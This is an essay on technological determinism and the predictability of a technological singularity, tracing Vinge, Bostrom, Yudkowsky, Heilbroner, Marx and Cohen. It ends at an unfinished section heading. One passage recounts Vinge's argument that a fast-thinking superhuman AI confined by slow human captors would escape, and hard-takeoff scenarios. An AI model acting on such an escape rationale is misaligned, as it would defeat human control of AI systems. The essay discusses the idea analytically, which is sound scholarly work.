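# Technological determinism and whether a singularity could be foreseen

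## The claims and the terms

The technological singularity is a supposed transition, usually brought on by machines more intelligent than people, after which human affairs no longer follow their old patterns. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have talked about one. The evidence is a single sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on.

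The phrase comes from mathematics. An essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves about as wildly as a function can. The textbook case is e^(1/z) at z = 0. As z approaches zero from the right, the function grows to infinity; from the left, it shrinks to zero; along the imaginary axis, it keeps circling without settling. No value at the point itself would fit all three. Nobody can tell how seriously the two mathematicians meant the comparison. Ulam's sentence describes a break in history, but it contains nothing about intelligent machines or whether anyone could see past the break, both of which later writers added.

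The word "singularity" is now common in discussions of artificial intelligence, but speakers mean different things by it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we're now, like, in the singularity". According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), this meant that AI could now improve itself. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also said that the singularity had begun, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund that he published in *Import AI 477* (2026). He mainly meant that science as a whole was about to speed up. In December, five months after saying the singularity had arrived, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", as Tom Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Sanders adds that the term has no agreed measurable threshold,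 which makes such inconsistencies hard to avoid.

The term "singularity" rests on two older ideas, that technology drives social change and that no one can predict where that change will lead. These ideas are separate, though people often assert them together, and each can be divided into narrower claims.

### Three claims in one word

Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, set out in 1998 to get a more focused argument going. Hanson, an economist, invited 34 people to comment on the version of the idea held by Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer whose 1993 essay made the word popular. Thirteen did. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that sometimes one author did so on different occasions. He separated three claims, which Tim Tyler reproduces in *The Singularity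 is Nonsense*:

- **Verticality:** at some point in time, technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates an artificial mind beyond the human.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point in time nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom's other name for this was the "prediction horizon".

Tyler objects that exponential growth, the kind most futurists describe, has no special point. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size (dx/dt = kx), it takes the same time to double at every stage, and any stretch of the curve looks like any other after a change of scale. A singularity in the mathematical sense needs faster growth. If x grows in proportion to the square of its size (dx/dt = kx²), each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2, x passes every bound by a finite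 date. Tyler finds practically no futurist who believes in that. Bostrom's wording does not require it either, so what counts as "extremely fast" is a matter of degree, and two people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether it has become vertical.

Each of the three claims can be true while the others are false. Better instruments and many more researchers could make technology advance rapidly without any superhuman intelligence, along a curve smooth enough to extrapolate. A superintelligence could exist but still have to wait for experiments, factory construction and customers' decisions, so that the world changed at a pace people could follow. And the future could be impossible to forecast even in a century of slow change without superhuman intelligence, if enough of what happened depended on accidents.

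One of the three could still cause another. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves an exchange in which Vinge replied to Bostrom that people already build devices that run simulations faster than brains do, and that the speedup would plausibly look like verticality. But that is a claim about how the world works, and it needs its own evidence. Bostrom was not at all sure that unpredictability would follow even if the other two came true.

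Some versions of the singularity idea exclude each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted singularity thinkers into three schools. One expects change to accelerate along smooth curves, and so claims to predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. Another holds that the future after smarter-than-human minds is completely unpredictable. A third expects an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in intelligence makes the next one easier and progress no longer follows the old curves. Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms of these views support one another but the strong forms conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI to make a forecast for 2099 contradicts both of the other schools.

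### Two theses about technology

Technological determinism also contains more than one claim. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism*, a college reference page, gives the usual two: technology develops along a path that culture and politics cannot influence, and technology in turn organises society. The first, the autonomy thesis, holds that nobody's choices much affect which technologies appear or in what order. The second, the social-effects thesis, holds that a technology, once it exists, largely determines the social arrangements that follow.

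A person can hold either thesis without the other. Perhaps any society that kept developing technology would have arrived at printing, steam power and the transistor in that order, but each society was free to decide how to use them. Or perhaps a city can choose freely between railways and motorways, but the choice then determines where its people live and work for a century. Constructivism denies both theses, holding that social groups, interests and institutions shape both what a technology becomes and what it does. Evidence against one thesis is not evidence against the other, and the debate has suffered from people treating it as if it were.

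One person can be more willing to accept one of the theses than another, as von Neumann was. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he argued that banning particular dangerous technologies would not work because the parts of technology are too intertwined, useful techniques are too close to harmful ones, and military rivalry rewards whoever breaks the ban. This is close to the autonomy thesis, with competition as the reason. He was more reserved about social effects. He thought that new weapons and communications were in total conflict with the existing system of nations, but he also called technology neutral, a means to any purpose, and did not claim to know what would replace that system.

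The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted claims that technology is a determining force by the reasons people give for them. On a normative account, technology is dominant because a society has come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity and has let its other standards lapse. On a law-like, or "nomological", account, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology permit only one course, whatever anybody values. On an unintended-consequences account, technology is beyond control because its makers cannot foresee all its effects. Bimber held that only the law-like account should be called determinism, and he had a point, since a society that judges everything by efficiency could in principle stop doing so. The unintended-consequences account also bears on whether a singularity could be foreseen, because anyone who holds it already accepts that some effects of technology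 cannot be predicted.

### The grain of a forecast

Whether the future is predictable depends a good deal on a forecast's grain, meaning how much detail it has to supply. This would have been true for someone in 1900 thinking about the motor car.

The coarsest forecast is that cars will spread. To make it, the forecaster needs to see that cars are getting cheaper and better and that horses are not. The next forecast adds a date, for instance that most American families will own a car within thirty years. That takes estimates of wages, road building and factory methods, and a war could make all of them wrong. The third is about general consequences, such as the growth of suburbs. Engineering is little help here, because the forecaster has to reason about people, who will put up with only so much travelling time and who like cheap land. The last is about which suburbs will be built. In 1947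 the builder William Levitt began putting up thousands of houses on Long Island potato fields, in what became Levittown. Nobody thinking about cars in 1900 could have predicted those fields, that builder or the mortgage rules that helped the buyers.

These levels are not strictly ordered, since a forecaster could be right about suburbs and wrong by twenty years about the date. Still, a more specific forecast can be wrong in more ways, and is more useful if it is right. A very general forecast can hardly fail. In 1900, "Transport will change" was almost certain to be true, but it was of no use to a farmer on Long Island.

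Grain, or level of detail, also affects the prediction horizon, the point beyond which a given observer can forecast nothing useful. Tyler argues that prediction does not break down everywhere at one date, since some things are unpredictable over a few seconds while others are highly predictable over billions of years. If so, each kind of question has its own horizon, and a claim like "the future after 2045 is unpredictable" is incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting, what they are predicting, and in how much detail.

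### Determined and foreseeable

The Middlebury page describes technology's independent path as "predictable", which confuses being determined with being foreseeable, an easy mistake to make. An outcome is determined if the earlier state of the world, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one possibility. It is foreseeable if some actual observer could know it in advance with useful confidence. Three of the four possible combinations of these properties certainly occur, and the fourth may too.

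| | Foreseeable | Not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Determined** | A solar eclipse | The weather on a given day a month ahead |
| **Not determined** | A casino's yearly takings | The content of a future discovery (arguably) |

Eclipses are easy to predict because the motions are regular and small measurement errors stay small, whereas in the atmosphere such errors grow. If an error doubles every two days, after thirty days it is about 33,000 times its original size, and a difference too small for any instrument to detect has become the difference between sun and storm. This can happen even if every change in the atmosphere is fully determined.

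A casino owner, by contrast, can budget for the year without knowing how any single bet will fall. On a roulette wheel with one zero, a bet on red loses 19 times in 37, so the house expects to keep 1/37 of the money staked, or 2.7 per cent. Over a hundred one-dollar bets that comes to $2.70, but chance typically moves the result by about $10 either way, so the house may well lose. Over ten million bets the expected takings are about $270,000 and the typical swing is only about $3,200, because the takings grow in proportion to the number of bets while the swing grows with its square root. A spinning wheel is arguably determined, but the sums would be the same if a device driven by radioactive decay replaced it.

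A future discovery is harder to place. Forecasting its full content seems to require making the discovery now. It is disputable whether that content is also undetermined, and someone who thinks nature allows only one next step would move the discovery up a row.

"Determined" also has a narrower sense in this debate. A physicist may think that everything is determined without thinking that technology determines it. Technological determinists must also claim that a given technology would have had much the same social result under other rulers, laws or beliefs. That claim could be true even if the result were as hard to predict as next month's weather. It could also be false in a society whose broad course was easy to predict because its habits and institutions were stable.

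### A forecast that denies forecasting

The claim that technology will transform society in ways nobody can foresee is itself a forecast about society. Von Neumann's essay contains an early example. He expected the crisis of technology to develop, by 1980, far beyond all earlier patterns, but wrote that "nobody can say" how it would end. He also wrote that the consequences of turning one chemical element into another on an industrial scale were hard to imagine, but that "the effects will be radical indeed". In the December 2026 interview that Sanders reports, Altman similarly predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold, while saying that it was hard to have a strong intuition about what future models could do, or how quickly.

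Stated without qualification, the position undermines itself, because if nothing about the later society can be known, then the size of the change cannot be known either. The natural way out, offered in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, is that we can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond anything we can now conceive, and so can expect profound change, without being able to say what the ideas or the change will be. This is a coarse forecast joined to a denial that finer ones are possible, and the two are consistent. The casino owner can likewise forecast the year's total but not the single bets. But the owner has a theorem to explain why the total is steady when the single bets are not. Someone who forecasts an unforeseeable transformation needs a comparably strong reason for thinking that the outline can be known when the details cannot. The expectation that superintelligent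 beings will have surprising ideas falls well short of that, because it leaves out whether the ideas would be carried out, how fast, and against what resistance.

Coarse forecasts from very able people sometimes fail. According to Ulam, von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading up to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were mostly "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, perhaps influenced by game theory.

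There are five positions on how far technology determines society and whether a singularity could be foreseen. Vinge and his followers hold that once minds greater than ours direct events, people can no more foresee society than an animal can foresee human society. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition pushes societies towards whatever technologies and institutions work best, largely regardless of what their members want. Constructivists reply that people with particular interests decide what a technology becomes and does, and could have decided differently. According to a philosophical argument best known from Karl Popper, nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, so nobody can predict a society that depends on it, with or without superhuman machines. Hanson and others believe that economics, physics and the study of goals still apply to a transformed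 society well enough to foresee it in outline.

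## The case that society after superhuman intelligence is unknowable

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, first spoke of a technological singularity on a conference panel in 1982 and made the full case at a NASA symposium eleven years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Enthusiasts had been making similar predictions about thinking machines for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

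### From smarter minds to an opaque wall

Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large networks could "wake up" together with their users. The link between a person and a computer could become so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but the routes are not independent. He wrote that the first three depended on better computer hardware, and in notes he added to the essay in 2003 he conceded that the biological route did too, indirectly (Vinge 2013, *Technological Singularity*). Four independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, would give a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, that at least one would succeed. Routes that share an obstacle can fail together, and in the extreme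 case four offer no better chance than one. In the same notes, Vinge considered the best argument against the idea of a singularity to be that engineers might get all the computing power they need and never master the software.

The next step in Vinge's argument is that machine intelligence would grow at a runaway pace. Animals, he argued, often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because they have to try things out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. They would also design more intelligent machines, each in less time than the last. Vinge credited this step to the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people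 need ever make. The step works only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and Vinge did not argue that it would, writing only that there seemed no reason why it should not.

Vinge thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the consequences. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology will do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". Ten years earlier, he had written in the magazine *Omni* that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, so that the world stayed intelligible (the passage is reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he got around the problem in his later novels by dividing the galaxy into zones that limit how far progress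 can go.

This is better evidence about novels than about the future. A novel must portray its characters in full detail and give them motives a reader can follow, which makes it about the most specific kind of forecast there is. A writer who cannot invent a believable conversation between two superintelligences could still correctly predict how much electricity they would use.

### A faster mind and a different kind of mind

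The most important distinction in the essay comes up in an argument about confining superhuman machines. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, thought that people could do this and use the machines' results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of planning for the prisoner would take a little over five minutes of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out. He called a mind like the prisoner's, human in kind but much faster, "weakly superhuman."

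Strong superhumanity would be different, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say how. He asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Running a dog's mind at a million times normal speed would fit those thousand years into less than nine hours, but presumably would not produce any human insight. He added in brackets that a dog mind that had been cleverly rewired and then run at high speed might be different. This aside shows that he thought the difference lay in how a mind is built, but *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, omits it.

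Only strong superhumanity would make the society that follows unknowable, rather than just hard to forecast. Suppose a weakly superhuman engineer designs in an afternoon a bridge that would have taken a human team a century. The team can still read the drawings and check them. The engineer has recognisable motives and uses concepts the team could learn, and people could have reached even her most surprising conclusions with enough time. A whole society of such minds would be very hard to forecast, because it would live through about 19,000 years in a week, and nobody alive 19,000 years ago could have foreseen the present. But this is the ordinary difficulty of predicting the distant future, reached sooner. Strong superhumanity would add a barrier that extra time does not remove. If people could not understand the ideas that governed the new society, they could observe it for a lifetime without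 knowing what was going on, just as a dog can live with a lawyer all its life without understanding the lawyer's work.

It is uncertain whether any such barrier exists above the human level. Vinge expects one by analogy with the gap between animals and humans, but the analogy may not hold. Dogs have no language or writing, whereas people can break a long proof into steps, write the steps down and leave the rest to their successors. Perhaps no idea lies beyond such a process, though some might take a very long time. The runaway argument does not settle the matter either, because it is mainly about running simulations faster, which gives weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity requires the further step of redesigning the mind. Fast minds with 19,000 years a week to work on the problem might well manage it. Vinge himself thought that most speculation about superintelligence never got beyond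 the weak model.

### Minds that outthink and events that outrun

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term. One is the prediction horizon, which Sandberg attributes to Vinge, where either rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. Vinge distinguished these two grounds in a 2001 remark preserved in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He said that von Neumann had expected technological progress to become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, whereas his own reason was that "the creative impetus would not be from us". Two other, unrelated grounds are that fields of technology may combine in ways that nobody tracking them separately would expect, and that the things social theories are about, such as individual persons, may stop existing in their present form.

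The argument from greater intelligence is easiest to see in chess. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to the strong claim of Vinge's school, as Yudkowsky described it in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, you must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would play. If a weaker player could always predict the computer's next move, she could make those moves herself and would be as strong as the computer. So she cannot always predict them.

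The proof is sound, but it assumes a time limit. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A beginner with a copy of the program, working through one position a minute with pencil and paper, would arrive at the same move after about 68,000 years, though without understanding it. The proof also applies only to single moves. A spectator who cannot guess any of them may still know who is going to win, so the argument rules out predicting the details of the future but not its broad outline.

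A separate problem is that society may change faster than anyone can study it. Suppose a commission needs two years to study how a new technology affects employment. If the conditions it describes last ten years, its findings are useful for eight, but if they last six months, the findings are out of date before anyone can read them. Vinge thought something like this was already happening to ideas. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

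The extreme case is a "hard takeoff", in which the transition happens too fast for anybody to respond. In a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge imagined an experiment that finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based the possibility partly on Slammer, a computer worm that infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes in January 2003. The analogy is weak because Slammer copied itself onto machines that were already running and connected, while a new society would need things that nobody had yet built.

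Speed alone is also a smaller obstacle to foresight than it seems. An analyst who has to keep up with fast events will fall behind, but a forecast made beforehand is no less accurate because the events take a week instead of a century. Analysts can speed up too. In a talk, Vinge (2005) hoped that people who amplified their own intelligence with machines could keep up as the runaway approached.

There are limits to what amplification could do. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates so quickly in forecasts over time that beyond some point more computing power doesn't help. If errors double every two days, as in the weather example, a forecaster who measures the present a thousand times more precisely gains only about twenty more days. If society is anything like the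 weather, superhuman minds would also be unable to foresee part of their own future, because errors would grow this way however intelligent the forecaster was.

### Converging technologies

In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a report called *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its editors, Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and William Bainbridge, a sociologist who also worked there, argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging. They reasoned that at the scale of a few billionths of a metre, the working parts of cells, computer chips and nerves are all arrangements of molecules, so a tool for arranging molecules is useful in all four fields.

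A brain implant shows how a forecast could miss an invention that depends on advances in several fields. It needs electrodes small enough to sit beside single nerve cells, coatings that living tissue will tolerate, software to decode the signals, and some knowledge of what the signals mean. Four specialists might each forecast their own field perfectly and still not foresee the implant.

Roco and Bainbridge's contributors listed twenty benefits they thought possible within ten to twenty years, including fast direct links between brains and machines that would change factory work and driving. Roco and Bainbridge did not themselves conclude that the future could not be foreseen. Inferring a prediction horizon from convergence requires a further argument, usually that there are too many combinations to follow.

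Each field is either in a combination or out of it, so *n* fields give 2ⁿ selections. One selection is empty and *n* contain a single field, which leaves 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more. Four fields give 16 − 4 − 1 = 11 combinations (six pairs, four triples and the full set), and ten fields give 1,024 − 10 − 1 = 1,013.

Statisticians use the same formula to count the possible interactions in an experiment with *n* treatments, each of which the experimenter can give or withhold. An interaction is an effect that a combination has beyond the effects of its parts. A forecaster who knew exactly what each of ten fields would do alone could therefore still be missing 1,013 interactions.

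But these are possible interactions, and most of them may have little or no effect. In designed experiments, a few single treatments and pairs usually account for most of the result, and interactions among five or six treatments seldom matter. This is only a hint, because history is not a designed experiment. Still, a combination of technologies has to work at a price somebody will pay, and most would fail to do so. The count also ignores importance. Computing and telecommunications are just one of the 1,013 combinations, but together they have changed daily life more than hundreds of the others are ever likely to. The count also depends on how people label things. If someone decides that hardware and software are separate fields, four fields become five and 11 combinations become 26, although nothing in the world has changed. Even an enormous number of possibilities need not make the total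 unpredictable, just as a casino owner can predict the overall result of ten million bets.

Convergence is a good reason to expect surprises, because one large, unforeseen interaction can ruin a forecast. But it does not imply a date after which forecasting fails, and it was a fair reason for caution long before computers existed.

Vinge later developed his own version in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), notes for a talk to AI researchers. He described the routes to superhuman intelligence as "concurrent and interacting", and asked what would happen if most or all of them succeeded. He had always compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, but now thought that a better comparison might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex new forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago. In that case people would have to deal with many unfamiliar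 kinds of mind at once, unless the first to arrive blocked the rest. That would be harder to foresee than the arrival of a single new kind. There would be more combinations to consider and, more importantly, each kind of mind would be part of the environment to which the others had to adapt.

### When one mind is no longer one person

Social scientists mostly assume that one mind goes with one body and one life. Economists give each person a single budget, courts look for the individual responsible, and elections give every adult one vote. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and he asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged".

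Suppose a lawyer who exists as software makes 500 copies of herself on Monday to prepare a case and merges them on Friday. It is unclear whether the population rose that week, how many votes she should have had in Wednesday's election, or whom a court should punish after the copies merge if one of them forged a document. Better data would not settle these questions, because they assume a kind of individual that no longer exists.

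This argument for unknowability would apply even to minds of ordinary ability, if they could be copied. But it shows only that our present concepts of the individual would fail, and other concepts might still work. Biologists already make sense of aspen groves in which thousands of trunks are a single organism, and of bacteria that pass genes to their neighbours. Economists study firms, which often merge and split. Vinge did not think the problem was hopeless. He suggested that people might one day distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them, and in 2010 he wrote that finding the new unit of natural selection, or creating one, might matter more than anything else to long-term optimism.

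### Inevitable, unknowable and open to influence

Vinge believed three things about the singularity that are hard to reconcile. He thought it was inevitable if it was possible at all. Even if every government were in deadly fear of it, he argued, the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought its aftermath was unknowable. He also thought people could influence the singularity, writing, "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions".

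The singularity could be inevitable and the society after it still unknowable, since a general forecast can be sound where more detailed ones fail. But Vinge's confidence that the singularity would come rests on a theory about how rivals behave, and he has to hold that this theory works until the singularity and then stops working. If superhuman minds also have rivals, some of the theory may still apply afterward, which is close to what Hanson argued in reply.

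It is hard to maintain both that the future is unknowable and that people can steer it. People could affect a future they knew nothing about, but they could not aim for a particular outcome. Bostrom objected that if nothing can be known about the aftermath, the chance of a good result must look the same whatever anyone does first, so there is no reason to prefer one beginning to another. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described this predicament in the nineteenth century. Transpolitica quotes his account of "singular points", where someone stands on a watershed and an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys they descend into. Someone standing there has great power over where they end up but no way to use it. Vinge's own image was an avalanche set off by something small, and he conceded that the right nudge might not be clear.

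The conflict disappears if the claim of unknowability is weaker. To have a reason for choosing, people need only know that one beginning makes a good outcome slightly more likely than another, say 51 per cent instead of 50. Vinge's wording varied. In a 1995 interview recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said that things were "completely unknowable" past the singularity, and in 2003 he told Blaschke that the world afterwards was "intrinsically unknowable". In his 2005 talk he wrote only that it was "less knowable" than before. Only the milder wording fits his practice, since his 1993 essay predicted that the world after the singularity would have very fast networks, minds that merge, and plenty of work for machines of merely human ability.

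The singularity can be inevitable and still open to influence if people can choose how it happens but not whether it does. But competition also narrows the choice of how. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so rivals would favour the more dangerous versions. By the same reasoning, they would avoid any path that was safer but slower. People would still be free to make choices that put them at little disadvantage in the race. In 2005, for example, Vinge suggested that public work on amplifying human intelligence deserved much more encouragement, since nobody could ban secret military work on it.

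How much these choices could change depends on how fast the transition happens. In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that a soft takeoff, lasting decades or perhaps more than a century, would leave room for planning and experiment, while one lasting a few hundred hours would be very hard to plan for. The version he feared most began with an arms race between two states, with the equivalent of decades of espionage taking place in the last few hours. In that case, the rivalry that made the singularity unavoidable would also leave no time to influence it.

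## The case that technology and competition decide social outcomes

Vinge thought the singularity was inevitable because rivals would build whatever gave them an advantage. That is mainly a claim about which machines will exist. An older tradition holds that machines, or the competition to use them, also determine what kind of society people live in.

### The hand-mill and the steam-mill

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". Taken literally, this is a bold form of the social-effects thesis, because it implies that anyone who knows a society's main machines can work out who rules it. Many Marxists have preferred not to take it literally, but the philosopher William Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, argued that Marx meant what he wrote and that the idea is less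 absurd than its critics suppose.

Marx's "productive forces" were tools, raw materials and people's ability to work, including their skills and knowledge. His "relations of production" were work relations (who does which job) and ownership relations (who controls the tools and the product). On Shaw's reading, growth in the productive forces changes work relations first. A steam engine can drive a hundred looms only if a hundred weavers come to the same building at the same hours. If the law ties those weavers to a lord's land, ownership relations hold back production, and eventually they change.

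If skills and knowledge count as productive forces, the thesis is no longer purely about technology. According to Brian Martin's review of the 1994 book that contains Bimber's chapter, Bimber held that only a narrow definition of technology, as physical artefacts, gives a true technological determinism, because wider definitions include social factors. Others reject Shaw's position altogether. In *What Makes Things Change?*, Tony Smith (1988) credited the philosopher Richard Miller with definitively refuting technological determinism, both as a reading of Marx and as a view of history.

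The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, divided Marx's line into two questions. One was whether technology develops in a fixed sequence. He thought it did, because inventors working separately often invent the same thing at the same time, and because technology rarely leaps ahead. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. He also suggested that many scientists would be willing to describe in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

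Heilbroner called this a plausible case, not a proof, and he added two reasons why a sequence should exist. What people can build is limited by what they understand and by what their workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria had a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders that fit their pistons closely. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to get these in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which takes capital that accumulates slowly.

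These constraints explain why some technologies cannot come early, but not why any has to come at all. They also leave much of the order open. Steam power has to follow ironworking, but no such dependency determines whether printing comes before or after gunpowder. Heilbroner partly recognized these limits. He noted that some societies had shown little interest in improving production, and he claimed a sequence only for societies that had shown such interest.

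Heilbroner also asked what a technology does to the society that has it. He thought it determines what jobs there are and how much supervision they need, but not who owns the factory. Nineteenth-century factories needed workers who would come to one place and keep strict hours, and more intricate production needed more supervision. But the Soviet Union had similar factories and no capitalists, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He wrote that nobody could tell whether the coming society of the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but that it would certainly bring the technician and the bureaucrat.

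Heilbroner also limited the claim to a period. In a market economy, inventors and manufacturers adopt whatever is profitable, and everyone else experiences the results as an impersonal force that nobody seems to have chosen. He thought the same would be true under a socialism that aimed at maximum production. Elsewhere, technology has less power of its own. The French and then the English invented a system of interchangeable parts, but it caught on only in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner therefore called determinism "peculiarly a problem of a certain historic epoch", in which technical change is fast and public control over it is weak. According to Martin, he weakened the claim further in a new chapter for the 1994 book, moving towards a "soft determinism" in which technology and society act on each other.

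If technology determines social outcomes only where people leave its adoption to the market, then the market is part of the cause, and a society could in principle change the market.

### Growth that nobody directs

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul believed that *la technique*, his term for the whole ensemble of efficient methods, grew by itself. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) reduced this belief to three conditions under which technique expands rapidly, whatever any individual decides: people everywhere are willing to seek out and use innovations, every technical field has an organised community of workers, and there are existing techniques to combine and modify. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the atomic bomb, illustrated the first condition in 1954. He had doubted whether the United States should develop a hydrogen bomb, but he testified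 that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Winner thought Ellul had several facts wrong, for instance in treating science and technique as the same thing, but found his general conclusion formidable. However, all three conditions are facts about how people behave, so technique is autonomous only as long as people keep behaving that way.

Winner called the situation "drift". He took an example from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s the herders began to use snowmobiles, which let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. They no longer needed to stay close to the animals through the winter, so tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the snowmobile chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines and sold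 their reindeer, and a very equal society quickly became unequal.

Nobody chose the inequality that followed when the herders freely adopted the snowmobile. Once the reindeer had gone wild, only organised groups on snowmobiles could round them up, so a family that preferred skis no longer had the choice it had a few years earlier.

### Why a society would come to fit its technology

Determinists need to explain how a technology gets the social arrangements that suit it. *technological inevitability* (2008) describes the usual explanation. A new technology opens up ways of producing things people value, and people and organisations notice and invest. Some fail and others succeed, so that over time somebody exploits everything the technology can do. This may require new institutions, and people see that opportunity too and act on it. The last step is the hardest to believe, because nobody can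 buy a new system of property law the way a manufacturer can buy a profitable machine.

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to make this step rigorous. He attributed two claims to Marx. The first is that productive forces tend to grow throughout history, because people face scarcity, are clever enough to find improvements, and are rational enough to keep them. The second is that the level of the productive forces explains the relations of production. Critics had found the second claim hard to reconcile with Marx's belief that capitalism had advanced technology more than any earlier system, since that belief seems to imply that the relations explain the forces.

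Cohen's solution was functional explanation, which explains why something exists by the effects it tends to have. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flying easier. In the same way, a society has private ownership of factories because, at that stage of technology, private ownership helps the productive forces to grow. When they have grown so much that private ownership holds them back, something else replaces it. Ownership can therefore have a large effect on technology, and it exists because of that effect.

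Jon Elster, a political theorist, objected that this lacks a mechanism. Hollow bones spread because birds with heavier bones left fewer descendants, not because they would be useful later. Unless historians can identify a similar process in societies, a useful institution may exist for another reason. Landlords may own the land because they have the soldiers, for example, and any benefit to agriculture may be a coincidence. Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. This is correct in principle, but the naturalists had thousands of species to compare, while historians have only a handful of transitions as large as the one from feudalism to capitalism.

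Shaw collects Marx's hints at a mechanism, which depends on people acting rationally. Marx wrote that "men never relinquish what they have won", so they change old arrangements that threaten their gains in productivity. They do this through a struggle between classes, which the class best able to organise the new productive forces tends to win. But overthrowing a social order is dangerous, and someone who stays at home benefits from the new order just as much as someone who fought for it. Rational people might therefore wait for others to act, and the old order might survive.

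Competition can decide social outcomes even if nobody wants the result. Suppose one way of organising work lets the groups that use it grow 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else, so the ratio of their resources to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.02 each year. If they begin with 1 per cent of all resources, they will hold 99 per cent after about 460 years (ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.02), because the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. With an advantage of 20 per cent, it takes about 50 years.

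So selection can work in society as it does in birds, and Cohen had listed competition between firms as one way functional explanations could be true. But how well it works depends heavily on the size of the advantage and how long selection takes. Over 460 years, a plague, a new religion or a better idea could easily upset an advantage of 2 per cent. Firms also compete within a system of property, so their competition can select machines and methods but not the system itself. Selecting among systems requires competition between whole societies, through war and trade.

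### Dafoe's mechanism

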